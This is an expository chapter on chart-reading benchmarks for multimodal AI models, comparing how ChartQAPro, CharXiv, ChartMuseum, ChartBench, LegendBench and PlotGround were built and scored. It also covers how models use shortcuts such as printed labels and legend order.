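By early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 90.5% on ChartQA. Several of ChartQA's developers concluded that the benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which top models score too high for a test to separate them. They built a harder successor, ChartQAPro (Masry, Islam et al., 2025).

ChartQAPro criticises ChartQA for taking its charts from a few sources with similar styles. It also objects that most of the charts have numbers printed on the marks, which reduces the need for visual reasoning, and that the questions mostly require simple data extraction or basic arithmetic. Huang and colleagues had earlier made almost the opposite complaint about the questions, saying that they focus too much on numerical and logical reasoning and neglect basic chart reading.

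Each complaint fits one half of ChartQA better than the other. "Simple extraction" fairly describes the machine-generated questions, whose answers already exist in the table. It is less fair to the human-written questions, because about three-quarters of them need two or more operations, although "basic arithmetic" describes most of those operations well enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 90.5% also can't come from the easy half alone. If the score weights the halves equally, as the test set does, the model must have answered at least 81% of the human-written questions correctly, even if it got every machine-generated one right.

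ChartQAPro has 1,341 charts and 1,948 questions. About 32% of the charts are bar charts and 26% are line charts. Another 19% are dashboards, which arrange several charts and key figures on one screen, and 14% are infographics, which combine charts with text and pictures. Only eight are scatter plots. The published paper gives 99 sources, mostly news sites, while an earlier preprint by Masry and colleagues gave 157. ChartQAPro lists 569 of the charts under just three sources: Google, the dashboard platform Tableau, and Pew.

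To check that the charts were more varied, the researchers used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, to measure the average distance between images in each benchmark. The distance was 0.53 for ChartQAPro and 0.26 for ChartQA. This supports the claim of greater visual variety, but it doesn't show whether the questions are deeper.

The questions fall into five groups:

- Reasoning questions (1,081) ask for calculations or for judgements about trends and outliers. One asks which line stays in the middle most of the time.
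- Conversational questions (311) depend on earlier ones. After two questions about peaks in a chart of tweets, the reader has to work out which peak "this" refers to in the third.
- Fact-checking questions (244) present a claim that the reader must judge true or false, such as that one games console sold exactly one-sixth as many units as another.
- Multiple-choice questions (214) offer four options.
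- Hypothetical questions (98) add an assumption. One asks what the share of male small business owners would be if it fell by 10 percentage points.

Some of these formats require less reasoning than they seem to. Answering the hypothetical question about business owners takes only retrieving one value and doing one subtraction. The question about the middle line does require visual inference, because the reader has to follow several lines across the whole chart.

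Judging by the published scores, about 19% of the questions have no answer in the chart, and a model must reply "unanswerable". These questions test whether a model detects missing information, which no PlotQA template does. They can also penalise factually correct answers. Asked when Spain's unemployment rate was highest, Qwen2-VL-7B replied 2013. The rate did peak that year, but the benchmark marked the reply wrong because the answer was not in the chart.

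Nine members of the team produced the questions with help from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. They wrote some examples, had the models draft more, then corrected the drafts and removed questions that were too simple, including those that needed only direct retrieval. The paper describes the questions as human-written, which is only partly true, and models from the same families as those that drafted them were later tested on them. A second team member also answered each question. This answer matched the first at first pass on only 66% of questions, and the two people settled the rest by discussion.

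Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best ChartQAPro score of the 21 models, 55.8%, which was almost 35 points below its ChartQA score. It got this result with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and scored 43.6% when it had to answer immediately. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 53.7%, GPT-4o 41.7%, and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, 37.2%. The human baseline was 85.0%, but it comes from one graduate student who answered 50 questions of each of the five types. That figure weights the types equally. Weighted by the number of questions of each type in the benchmark, as the models' scores are, it is about 84%.

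Harder questions must account for much of Claude's fall, along with busier charts and values that are not printed. Unfamiliar chart types do not explain it, because Claude scored only 58% on bar charts, which also make up most of ChartQA. It scored about the same on dashboards (57%) and infographics (59%), and worse on line charts (51%).

An error analysis of 150 samples helps to separate these causes. Proprietary models such as Claude failed mainly by misreading values, especially on crowded charts or where they had to estimate a value from a mark's height or area. One question asked which airline's greenhouse gas emissions had increased most between 2008 and 2014. Claude estimated both values for each airline, subtracted, and chose American Airlines. The method was sound, but the estimates were wrong, and the correct answer was United. Smaller open models also failed at arithmetic and often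 could not follow the instruction to reason in steps. A low score on ChartQAPro can therefore come from shallow failures such as misread values, even on questions that require more than retrieval.

The table below compares the three benchmarks. Their papers do not use the depth scale, so the depth rows are estimates based on the published question types and examples.

| | ChartQA (2022) | EvoChart-QA (2024) | ChartQAPro (2025) |
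|---|---|---|---|
| Source of charts | Statista, Pew, Our World in Data, OECD | 140 websites | 99 listed sources, mostly news sites |
| Chart types | Bar, line, pie | Bar, line, pie, scatter | Mainly bar, line, dashboards, infographics |
| Structure | Rare | Some | Rare |
| Value retrieval | Most of the machine-generated half, about a quarter of the human-written half | Nearly all | Mostly as a step in longer questions |
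| Calculation | About three-quarters of the human-written half | None, by design | Most questions |
| Visual inference | Rare | Rare | A minority |
| Inference from domain knowledge | None | None | None |

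## CharXiv: scientific figures with questions that need no science

Most charts in ChartQA and its successors come from websites for the general public. Figures in research papers are often denser, with several panels in one image and labels full of symbols. After finding that several open models did much worse on altered versions of items from older benchmarks, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) built *CharXiv* from figures on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before publication. Someone with no training in a paper's field should still be able to answer the questions from the image alone.

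### Choosing the charts

Wang and colleagues downloaded the papers posted between January 2020 and September 2023 in eight subjects: physics, mathematics, statistics, quantitative biology, computer science, quantitative finance, economics, and electrical engineering and systems science. They left out earlier years because they found the figures less complex and less diverse. Most figures in these papers are diagrams, illustrations or photographs, so it took four steps to find suitable charts:

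1. The researchers used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to turn each figure into a list of numbers and compare it with the average for charts in older benchmarks. They kept figures with a similarity of at least 0.65.
2. They drew 750 of the remaining figures at random for each subject and year. Graduate students looked at ten at a time and picked one that was a chart and looked different from earlier picks.
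3. They removed near-duplicates, meaning charts with a similarity of 0.95 or more to another candidate.
4. They removed charts that were blurry or lacked clear labels.

This left 2,323 charts. The candidates were 750 figures per subject per year, which comes to 24,000 figures across eight subjects and four years, or 2,400 groups of ten. If the students picked one figure from every group, the last two steps removed only 77 charts, so the benchmark's variety depends mostly on the students' choices and on which figures passed the first filter.

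### What the similarity filter may have missed

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The older charts came from FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA, so they were bar, line, pie and scatter charts. A scientific chart that looks very different from these could score below the 0.65 threshold, and the students would never see it. Wang and colleagues chose that threshold to balance finding charts against covering a diverse range of them.

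The filter did not remove every unusual chart type. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Wang, Xia and colleagues report a long tail of chart types, including contour plots, heatmaps and a group of still rarer ones. Unusual formats also seem to be scarce in papers generally. In *VeriSciQA* (2025), another question set based on arXiv figures, 47.7% of the figures are line plots, 0.7% are box plots, and 0.5% are unusual types such as radar charts. CharXiv's eight subjects also don't include medicine, so survival curves would probably be rare even without a filter.

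CharXiv's charts may be simpler than those in at least one field, astronomy. In *DomainCQA*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) rated charts on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a chart has more than two colours or extensive annotations. Most CharXiv charts had one to four of these features, while a set from astronomy papers centred on four to six. But astronomy charts may be busier than those in other fields, and CharXiv's were the most complex among the older benchmarks compared.

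If the filter removed many unusual charts, it probably raised scores for basic reading. Most models had more trouble describing contour plots and heatmaps than common chart types, and all of them struggled with the rarest group. The effect on harder questions is less clear, because most models did poorly on those about bar charts and box plots, which are fairly ordinary. Sorting a random sample of the rejected figures by hand would show how many charts the filter removed.

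### Descriptive questions

Each chart has five questions. Four are *descriptive* questions about the chart's basic elements. Annotators chose these four from 19 templates, which fall into five groups. The shares below follow from the published scores for the validation set, the 1,000 charts whose answers are public.

| Group | Example | Share | Humans | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | What is the label of the x-axis? | 42% | 91.4% | 82.4% |
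| Enumeration | What are the names of the labels in the legend? | 31% | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| Pattern recognition | Do any lines intersect? | 11% | 95.6% | 90.2% |
| Counting | How many lines are there? | 10% | 93.4% | 85.5% |
| Compositionality | How many labeled ticks are there across all axes? | 6% | 92.9% | 59.8% |

Most of the templates concern the chart's structure or ask the model to copy printed text, and none asks for the value of a bar, line or point. The two that come closer to visual inference, which ask whether any lines intersect and what the general trend is, account for only about 5% of the descriptive questions.

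One of the four descriptive questions for each chart is deliberately unanswerable. It might ask for the highest number on a colour scale when the chart has no colour scale, and the correct response is "Not Applicable". Some weaker models were good at spotting one kind of missing element and bad at another. IDEFICS 2 Chatty, an open model, got nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions about titles and axis labels wrong, but more than 90% of those about intersecting lines and legends right.

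### Reasoning questions

The fifth question is a *reasoning* question, which requires comparing, estimating or combining information from the chart. Graduate students saw ten suggested questions and answers from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, and could use one, adapt one or write their own. Tang and colleagues object that having people refine a model's questions may make the questions less realistic and less varied. They also criticise CharXiv for taking all its charts from a single source.

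Every reasoning question has one of four answer types. The examples are reworded for length.

| Answer type | Definition | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in chart | Words printed in the chart | Which country's Google searches for "cough", "fever" and "sick" bounced shortly after April? | Sweden |
| Text in general | A phrase that is easy to verify but need not appear in the chart | In which panel do the three quantile curves agree most between levels 0.2 and 0.8? | Row 2, column 4 |
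| Number in chart | A number printed in the chart | Around which labeled value on the axis do all the curves intersect for the third time? | 8 |
| Number in general | An exact number, to a stated precision, that need not appear in the chart | How many points have values worse than −9%? | 4 |

The model also receives instructions that depend on the answer type. When the answer is a number in the chart, the model must give a number printed there, even if it is only approximately right. For example, one question asks how many objects a detection system missed at a certain setting, and the correct answer is 6,000. The model only has to choose the right printed number, not estimate the curve's exact height. This makes the answer easier to check but the reading less precise.

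CharXiv's reasoning questions require visual inference more often than ChartQA's do. For example, finding the third intersection of several curves or judging how closely three curves agree requires looking at their whole course. Other questions are shallower. Wang and colleagues published 30 reasoning questions that six representative models all got wrong, and at least 14 ask for an extreme, such as the largest, lowest or furthest item. Some of these require little more than finding the longest bar. Another asks which interval has the largest area under a curve, which requires visual inference unless the reader estimates many values and adds them up.

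### The results at release

GPT-4o was the best of the 24 models in the original study. It answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for people. On the descriptive questions, it scored 84.5% and people scored 92.1%. GPT-4o's scores on the other 1,323 charts, whose answers are private, were almost the same.

Four-fifths of the questions are descriptive, so a single overall score would hide most of the difference in reasoning. The last column shows what each score would be if all the questions counted equally.

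| | Reasoning | Descriptive | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.5% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 84.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4V | 37.1% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 32.2% | 73.7% | 65.4% |
| InternVL Chat V1.5 (best open model) | 29.2% | 58.5% | 52.6% |

GPT-4o trails people by 33 points on the reasoning questions, but by only 13 points when the descriptive and reasoning scores are combined. Some researchers report the combined score. Lu and colleagues list an overall CharXiv score of 49.1% for MiniCPM-V2.6, a small open model that answered 54.1% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 29.2% of the reasoning questions.

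The two scores also measure partly different abilities. Wang and colleagues found that models with strong reasoning scores also had strong descriptive scores, but not the reverse. DeepSeek VL scored 17 points higher than another open model, MoAI, on descriptive questions, yet their reasoning scores were about the same (17.1% and 17.5%).

Among the reasoning questions, GPT-4o was furthest behind people on those whose answer is a number that may not appear in the chart. It answered 34.5% of these correctly, compared with 83.4% for people. One asks for the interquartile range of a box plot (the length of the box), rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.02. GPT-4o correctly subtracted one end of the box from the other, but it estimated the ends at −0.05 and 0.1 and answered 0.16 instead of 0.14. In the 30 published failures, the models mostly got the facts of the chart wrong, whether or not they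 wrote out their reasoning. They seldom misread printed text or ignored instructions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.2% on the reasoning questions by mid-2026, according to the tracking site LLM Stats.

### Counting ticks and finding panels

Counting the labeled ticks on the axes separated people from models better than any other descriptive task. People were right 92.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o and 5.8% for InternVL Chat V1.5. Twenty of the 24 models scored below 10%.

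In one example, the task is to count the tick labels on both axes. The horizontal axis has seven, from 0 to 300 in steps of 50, and the vertical axis has nine, from 0.00 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05, for a total of 16. GPT-4o listed the vertical labels in steps of 0.10, counted five and answered 12. It added correctly but had skipped four labels. Counting labels is a structure question, the shallowest level on the depth scale, yet it was harder for GPT-4o than the average descriptive question. Understanding a chart doesn't require counting ticks, but a model that gets their spacing wrong may also misread the values between them.

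Accuracy on descriptive questions also fell when a figure had six or more panels, by 10% to 30% for proprietary models and by 30% to 50% for open ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that open models did worse because they had trained on datasets such as DVQA and ChartQA, whose charts have no subplots.

Many of these errors came from reading the wrong part of the figure. When asked for the title of the panel in row 4, column 4 of one figure, GPT-4o answered "Sadness", Claude 3 Sonnet "Fear" and Reka Core "Pain". The correct title was "Sensitivity". Reasoning scores showed no clear relation to the number of panels, possibly because descriptive questions identify a panel by its position, while a reasoning question can identify it by its content or concern the whole figure.

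### Why people scored only 80.5%

A human score of 80.5% is low for questions that are supposed to have clear answers and need no special knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that automated grading or participants' mistakes might explain it. Grading probably accounts for little of the shortfall, since the model judge agreed with human graders 98.5% of the time in a check of 400 questions.

Some of the questions are also unclear. One asks for which model the percentage for the US is largest. The listed answer is "Misalignment", but Wang and colleagues note that a reader might not count this as a model and would then answer "Quad". If there are many such questions, a perfect reader could not score 100%, and a model that scored above 80.5% would not necessarily read figures better than a careful person.

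### The case for leaving out domain knowledge

Wang and colleagues designed the reasoning questions to require only visual and numerical reasoning, without advanced knowledge of the field or access to the figure's caption or surrounding text. They criticise MMC, an earlier benchmark, because some of its harder questions cannot be answered from the chart alone. For example, a reader might have to know which algorithm an abbreviation in the legend stands for. If a model gets such a question wrong, it is hard to tell whether it misread the lines or didn't know the abbreviation. Kahou and colleagues had made a similar argument for FigureQA's artificial charts, and Wang and colleagues apply it to real ones.

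Leaving out domain knowledge also makes the answers easier to check. Graduate students at Princeton wrote and verified the answers for charts from eight subjects. They could count the points below a line in any of these charts, but they would have needed specialists to judge what the points imply about a star or a financial market.

CharXiv questions can still require some outside knowledge, since Wang and colleagues exclude only *advanced* knowledge. The box plot question, for example, requires knowing what an interquartile range is, which the chart does not explain. A model can also use outside knowledge when a question doesn't call for it. All six models whose answers appear in the paper answered "Italy" to the question about Google searches, but the correct answer was Sweden. They may have misread the lines or associated Italy with Europe's first wave of COVID-19.

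### The case against

Lu and colleagues object that CharXiv and other well-known chart benchmarks are "deliberately knowledge-agnostic", so they can't show whether a model can combine what it sees with scientific knowledge. One of their examples is a scatter plot of galaxies' redshift against their magnitude. Redshift measures how much a galaxy's light has stretched on its way to Earth, and magnitude measures how bright the galaxy looks. A reader without astronomy can see that fainter galaxies tend to have higher redshifts. To recognize this as evidence that the universe is expanding, the reader also has to know that faintness indicates distance and that redshift indicates movement away from Earth.

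One of CharXiv's questions supports the objection. It shows a plot of partial autocorrelations, which statisticians use to decide how many past values of a series they need to predict the next one. The task is to find the length of the longest run of decreasing consecutive points, which is 5. A statistician would have little reason to ask this, and a model could answer it correctly without knowing what the plot is for.

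Most of CharXiv's descriptive questions do focus on superficial visual cues, but comparing the areas under a curve is not superficial, so Lu and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that existing benchmarks focus on such cues. Knowledge questions also have problems. On those in AstroChart, Lu and colleagues' astronomy benchmark, four astronomy researchers scored 39% and the best models about 74%, which may reflect the models' recall more than their ability to read figures.

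CharXiv is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can read a scientific figure, but a high score is not evidence that the model understands the science. A benchmark could test both by asking two questions about the same figure, such as the earlier questions about the invented drug chart, one on the constant rate and one on the saturated enzymes. A model that gets only the rate question right has probably read the chart but lacks the pharmacology. If it gets only the enzyme question right, it has probably guessed or relied on memory.

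## How printed text lets a model answer without reading the marks

When a chart has data labels, a model can often answer a question about it by calculating from the printed numbers, as it can with the chart of two drugs.

An invented bar chart shows visits to four town libraries in one year, in thousands: Ashby 47, Burley 52, Carrow 31 and Denton 44. The vertical axis has labels at 0, 20, 40 and 60, and the question is "How many more visits did Burley have than Carrow?"

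Suppose each bar in a chart has its value printed above it. To find the difference between Burley and Carrow, a model can read "52" above "Burley" and "31" above "Carrow" and subtract. It can match each number to the right name using only the positions of the text. If Carrow's bar were drawn at the wrong height but still labeled 31, the model would give the same answer.

Now remove the four numbers and leave everything else in place. The model has to judge that Burley's bar ends a little over halfway from 40 to 60, and Carrow's a little over halfway from 20 to 40. Small errors in these estimates can spoil the answer:

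| | True value | Estimate from the bar | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burley | 52 | 53 | 1.9% |
| Carrow | 31 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Difference | 21 | 23 | 9.5% |

Both estimates are within 5% of the true values, but the difference between them is not within 5% of the true difference, so a scoring rule with a 5% margin would count the answer as wrong. Removing the labels matters less for questions such as which library had the fewest visits, because the model only has to find the shortest bar.

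### Answering from extracted text

Tang and colleagues tested how far printed text alone would take a model. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two steps:

1. The model received a chart without its question and listed the explicit text, such as the title, axis labels, legend entries and printed values. Its instructions were not to estimate any value from the axes, and to write that extraction was impossible instead.
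2. The model then received this list and the question, but no image.

| Benchmark | Extracted text only | Chart image |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.1% | 87.4% |
| ChartMuseum | 15.2% | 61.3% |

With the text alone, Claude reached 85% of its normal score on ChartQA but only a quarter of its normal score on ChartMuseum. This fits how Masry and colleagues built ChartQA, since they made sure their question writers could see the data labels.

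Besides the printed text, the lists gave the colour of each legend entry and printed value, so a model could use them to answer "What is the value of the orange bar?" Recording those colours required looking at the marks, though not measuring them. The 74.1% may also include questions that Claude could have answered without any information from the chart, because the experiment had no control in which Claude saw only the question.

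The result shows that printed text is enough to answer most ChartQA questions, but not that Claude uses only the text when it has the image. To find out, researchers have to change either the text or the marks while keeping the other fixed.

### Plots without text

Tang and colleagues also tested Claude on generated plots with no written content to extract. They wrote 13 questions about five types of plot:

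| Plot type | What the questions ask |
|---|---|
| Density plot | Which figure has one, two or three peaks? |
| Histogram | Which figure is skewed left, skewed right, uniform or symmetric? |
| Line chart | Which figure is the most volatile, or the most stable? |
| Scatter plot | Which figure shows the strongest or weakest clustering? |
| Violin plot (an outline that is widest where values are most common) | Which figure has the largest or smallest range? |

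Each image contained three to nine figures, either layered or in separate panels. Two computer science researchers answered 1,560 items, and their accuracy generally stayed perfect regardless of the number of figures. Claude's accuracy on histograms fell steadily as the number of figures grew. On the other figure types, its accuracy tended to fall or level off, at or below human accuracy.

Part of Claude's decline could come from guessing. If one figure is correct, a random guess succeeds a third of the time with three figures and a ninth of the time with nine. A model that recognised the right figure in half of the images and guessed in the rest would score lower as figures were added, even if its vision did not get worse. But this would not explain why Claude had to guess where people did not. The test covers a single model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

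### ChartMuseum's questions and scores

ChartMuseum applies the same idea to real charts. Thirteen computer science researchers collected 928 charts from 184 websites and wrote all the questions without help from a language model. Another researcher answered each question independently and discussed any disagreement with its writer. Each item took about 20 minutes, and the whole set took about 400 hours.

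ChartMuseum's rules for writing questions made guessing and approximate answers less useful. Each question had to have at least four possible answers, which excluded yes/no questions. If a chart had no printed values, the question had to ask for a comparison with one clear answer rather than an estimate. The benchmark therefore tests how well models compare and follow marks more than how precisely they measure them.

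One question that needs both textual and visual reasoning concerns a flow diagram of the 8.3 billion tonnes of plastic ever produced. It asks how much was recycled before being incinerated. The diagram prints these percentages of the total:

- 6% went to recycling, and 1% of the total came back into use afterwards. The other 5% was recycled but then left use.
- 59% ended up discarded, including 55% discarded after a single use. The remaining 4% was recycled first.

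That leaves 5% − 4% = 1% that was recycled and then incinerated, or 0.083 billion tonnes. The chart prints all the numbers, but the reader has to follow the bands to know which ones to subtract. OpenAI's o3 assigned the whole 5% to incineration and answered about 0.4 billion tonnes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the chart did not contain the answer.

The table shows percent accuracy on the 1,000 test questions when the benchmark came out in May 2025, and the number of questions in each class.

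| Model | Visual (510) | Both needed (133) | Either works (234) | Textual (123) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| o4-mini | 51.2 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (joint best open model) | 30.4 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 68.3 | 38.5 |

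All five models did much worse on visual questions than on textual ones. Letting Claude reason at length before answering raised its overall score only to 61.7%, so more reasoning in words did not close the gap.

People scored 93% overall by majority vote, and between 76% and 96% individually. They answered 56 of the 57 visual questions in their sample correctly, and therefore 37 of the other 43 (86%). Gemini's score on the non-visual questions works out to 73%, which is 13 points behind people, compared with a gap of about 45 points on the visual questions. The human sample is small, but this pattern makes it unlikely that the visual questions were simply harder for everyone.

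Some questions in the textual class also require reading the marks. One, about a scatter plot of cost per 100 calories against calories per gram, asks which meat gives the most grams for five dollars. A model must estimate each point's position before it can multiply. Such questions probably help explain why Claude scored only 15.2% from extracted text, even though 36% of the test questions are in the "textual" or "either works" class.

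### How models went wrong on ChartMuseum

Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer could contain more than one type of error.

| Error | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the wrong colour, shape or pattern | 34% | 28% |
| Wrongly comparing sizes, heights or shades | 28% | 26% |
| Misjudging the course of a line or arrow | 14% | 12% |
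| Misreading a position or value | 6% | 28% |
| Missing the visual solution (a "strategy error") | 16% | 2% |
| Going wrong in textual reasoning | 6% | 2% |

The researchers left out questions from the textual class, which partly explains the low share of textual errors. Strategy errors are the most relevant to the printed-text shortcut, because in these cases the model often tried to work with numbers when a visual comparison would have been enough.

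One such question asks how many years had 12 or fewer posts about decision fatigue. The line chart prints values for only a few years, including 12 for 2016. A reader can compare the height of every other point with that one. The line slopes down into 2016, so 2015 must be above 12, and the correct answer is five years. Claude listed the printed values, estimated the rest and put 2012 to 2015 below 12, so it answered six.

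Gemini made a similar mistake in 3 of its 14 value errors. It estimated the objects' values and compared the numbers, when it only needed to see which object was larger. These written solutions are better evidence of how a model reaches its answer than the extraction experiment is, although a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect that process.

### The same data with and without labels

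A more direct test is to draw the same data twice, once with data labels and once without. *ChartBench* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2023) includes this comparison in a larger benchmark of generated charts. Its test set has 2,100 charts of 42 types, and 76% of the charts have no data labels.

Most of its questions use a measure called Acc+, which makes guessing harder. The benchmark turns each question into two statements that differ only in one value, and takes the wrong value from elsewhere in the same chart. For the library chart, the statements might be "Burley had 52,000 visits" and "Burley had 31,000 visits". A model scores only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one:

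Acc+ = (number of pairs with both statements judged correctly) / (number of pairs)

A model that guesses at random on each statement scores about 25%, and one that always agrees or always disagrees scores zero. Xu and colleagues also report how often a model gives the same verdict on both statements, which they call the confusion rate. Across the whole benchmark, this was 26% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-4V.

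The next table compares charts drawn from the same data tables. The first four rows use Acc+, while the fifth covers questions with numeric answers and counts a response as correct if it is within 5%.

| Task | GPT-4V, labels | GPT-4V, no labels | GPT-4o, labels | GPT-4o, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the chart type | 92.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Extracting a value | 72.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
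| Comparing values | 67.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Judging overall features, such as the maximum | 72.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Giving a number | 82.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 32.5% |
| Average | 77.4% | 43.0% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

Removing the labels lowered GPT-4V's average score by 34 points and GPT-4o's by 22. Scores fell most where the model had to produce or check a number. GPT-4V's 7.5% on value extraction is lower than coin-flipping would score, so it must often have given the same verdict on both statements. That makes the 7.5% hard to interpret on its own, but the fall from 82% to 15% on number questions supports the same conclusion and doesn't have this problem.

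The results also suggest that GPT-4o was using the marks. It scored 80% when comparing values on unlabeled charts, which is hard to explain otherwise. Its main weakness was turning the marks into numbers. It scored 7.5 points higher without labels than with them, but this difference could be due to chance. Both models' Acc+ scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 questions per cell, so the gain amounts to about three questions.

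People also find it harder to read values without labels, and the comparison has no human baseline. The fall in scores therefore reflects both the harder task and any reliance the models had on printed text.

*ChartAgent* tested GPT-4o on a larger set of ChartBench questions, where it scored 94.3% on labeled charts and 36.2% on unlabeled ones, although these were not matched pairs. Its score on the unlabeled charts rose to 60.8% when the researchers gave it software tools that could, for example, isolate a bar, separate the slices of a pie or locate the numbers on an axis. Many of the answers could therefore be found from the image, but GPT-4o could not measure the marks well enough without the tools.

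Removing labels still made a model from 2025 less accurate. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, drew 50 bar, line and pie charts with and without labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for their values. With labels, its answers were off by an average of 1.3% to 1.8% of the correct value, depending on the prompt. Without them, the average error was 7.2% to 7.4%. A few large errors can raise such an average, so the typical error may have been smaller.

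The same researchers built a test of 3,600 charts with no data labels, and edited the labels out of real charts by hand. On this test, they measured each error as a share of the chart's largest value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error was 3.8% on bar charts and 2.6% on scatter plots, but 28.0% on radar charts, which plot values along spokes from a centre. The model could read marks, but its accuracy depended heavily on chart type.

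Training can reduce the problem. He et al. taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to read single marks in a coordinate system before teaching it to extract whole tables. Its average error fell from 16.0% to 4.9%, lower than that of any of the much larger models they tested.

### Changing the legend

A legend is also printed text, but a model can use it properly only by connecting it to the marks. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection by editing the legends of generated charts while keeping the data fixed. Some edits changed only the legend's presentation, such as its position or the order of its entries, and the correct answer stayed the same. Others changed which colour or symbol stood for which series, so the model had to follow the new legend.

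When the legend's meaning changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the new correct answer in 80.2% of cases. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so in only 31.0%, even though it answered 64.2% of all individual questions correctly. When the researchers hid legend information that a question required, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 95.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini declined 4.1% of the time.

In one experiment, a model used a shortcut even though it had the image. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, for the rank of a series in a chart, and rotated the order of the legend entries. When the series' place in the legend matched its true rank, the model was right 58% of the time. When they differed, its accuracy fell to 30%, and 36% of its answers gave the series' place in the legend instead. The marks stayed the same, so the order of the legend entries must have influenced the answers.

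Zhang and colleagues also grouped the questions into chains. In a typical chain, the model has to identify what a legend entry looks like, find the marks that belong to it, read the value of one of them, and then answer a question that depends on all three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.8% of the individual questions correctly but completed only 52.4% of the chains without an error. Independent errors would explain much of this gap, since at the accuracies reported for each step they would leave about 57% of three-step chains and 45% of four-step chains fully correct. The researchers take the gap as a sign that correct answers can hide failures at earlier steps, but the edited legends are stronger evidence of shortcuts.

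### Whether newer models still need the labels

The strongest models of 2026 depend on printed values much less than GPT-4V did. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) gave an early sign of this when it retested questions that GPT-4V had failed. GPT-5 made smaller errors than GPT-4o. Adding a description of the chart to the prompt had little effect and sometimes made GPT-5 worse. The choice of questions favoured GPT-5, because GPT-4V, which had already failed them, is closely related to GPT-4o.

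In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,119 questions about figures in biology preprints and computed the answers from data files that the scientists had published with the figures. They excluded panels with the exact values printed on them, so a model had to read the marks.

| Model | Within 5% | Within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
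| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |

On these questions, data labels could have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by at most 12.5 points under the 5% rule. But the figures may be easier to read than average, because the pipeline favoured large, uncrowded marks and discarded a question if an AI agent's reading of the figure was far from the computed answer. The results also concern single values, so they show that the best models can measure marks but don't show whether they can draw deeper conclusions from them.

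Even when charts had no data labels, models tended to rely on the numbers printed along the axis. In one bar chart with axis labels from 0 to 4, a bar with a value of 4.99 extended well past the last label. Eight of the 16 models answered exactly 4, and only three answered 5. Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, caused further errors. One model answered 300 for a point at about 253. The two values look close on such an axis, but 300 is 19% too high.

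*PlotGround* also gave Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, 500 questions about papers whose full text it could read. The agent scored 90.0% when it also had the figures, 97.4% when it had the data tables instead, and 98.2% when it had both. With both, it opened the table for 492 questions and looked at a figure for only 20. This was sensible, because it answered more accurately with the tables and they cost less to use. Data files are not the same as labels on a chart, but the agent seldom looked at figures when it could get the numbers as text, even though it could read figures well.

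## Guessing from the question and learning the style of the test

A model that works from printed labels still takes its answer from the chart. But a model can also get an item right without using the chart, by guessing a likely answer from the question or by remembering the item from its training. Even when a model uses the chart, training on very similar items can make it seem more capable than it is.

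### What a guess is worth

Researchers measure guessing by giving the model the question without the chart, which is called a text-only control. They compare the model's score with the chance level, the score random answers would get.

The chance level depends on the form of the answer. For the chart of four libraries, "Did Burley have more visits than Carrow?" has two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. "Which library had the most visits?" has four, so the chance level is 25%. An open question such as "How many visits did Burley have?" has no fixed chance level. A random number would almost never be right, but some open answers are easy to predict. For example, a model that always answers "three" when asked how many lines a chart has will be right fairly often.

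These levels hold only if the correct answers are evenly spread. If "yes" is correct for 70% of a benchmark's yes/no questions, a model can score 70% by always saying yes. Kahou and colleagues balanced FigureQA's answers to prevent this.

A model can also score below chance, often because it does not answer in the required form. *Rethinking Comprehensive Benchmark for Chart Understanding* (Shen, Qigqi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the open model Mini-Gemini got 9.7% on one group of true/false questions because it often replied with neither "true" nor "false". The questions come from the paper's benchmark, SCI-CQA, which uses figures from computer science papers.

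### CharXiv without the charts

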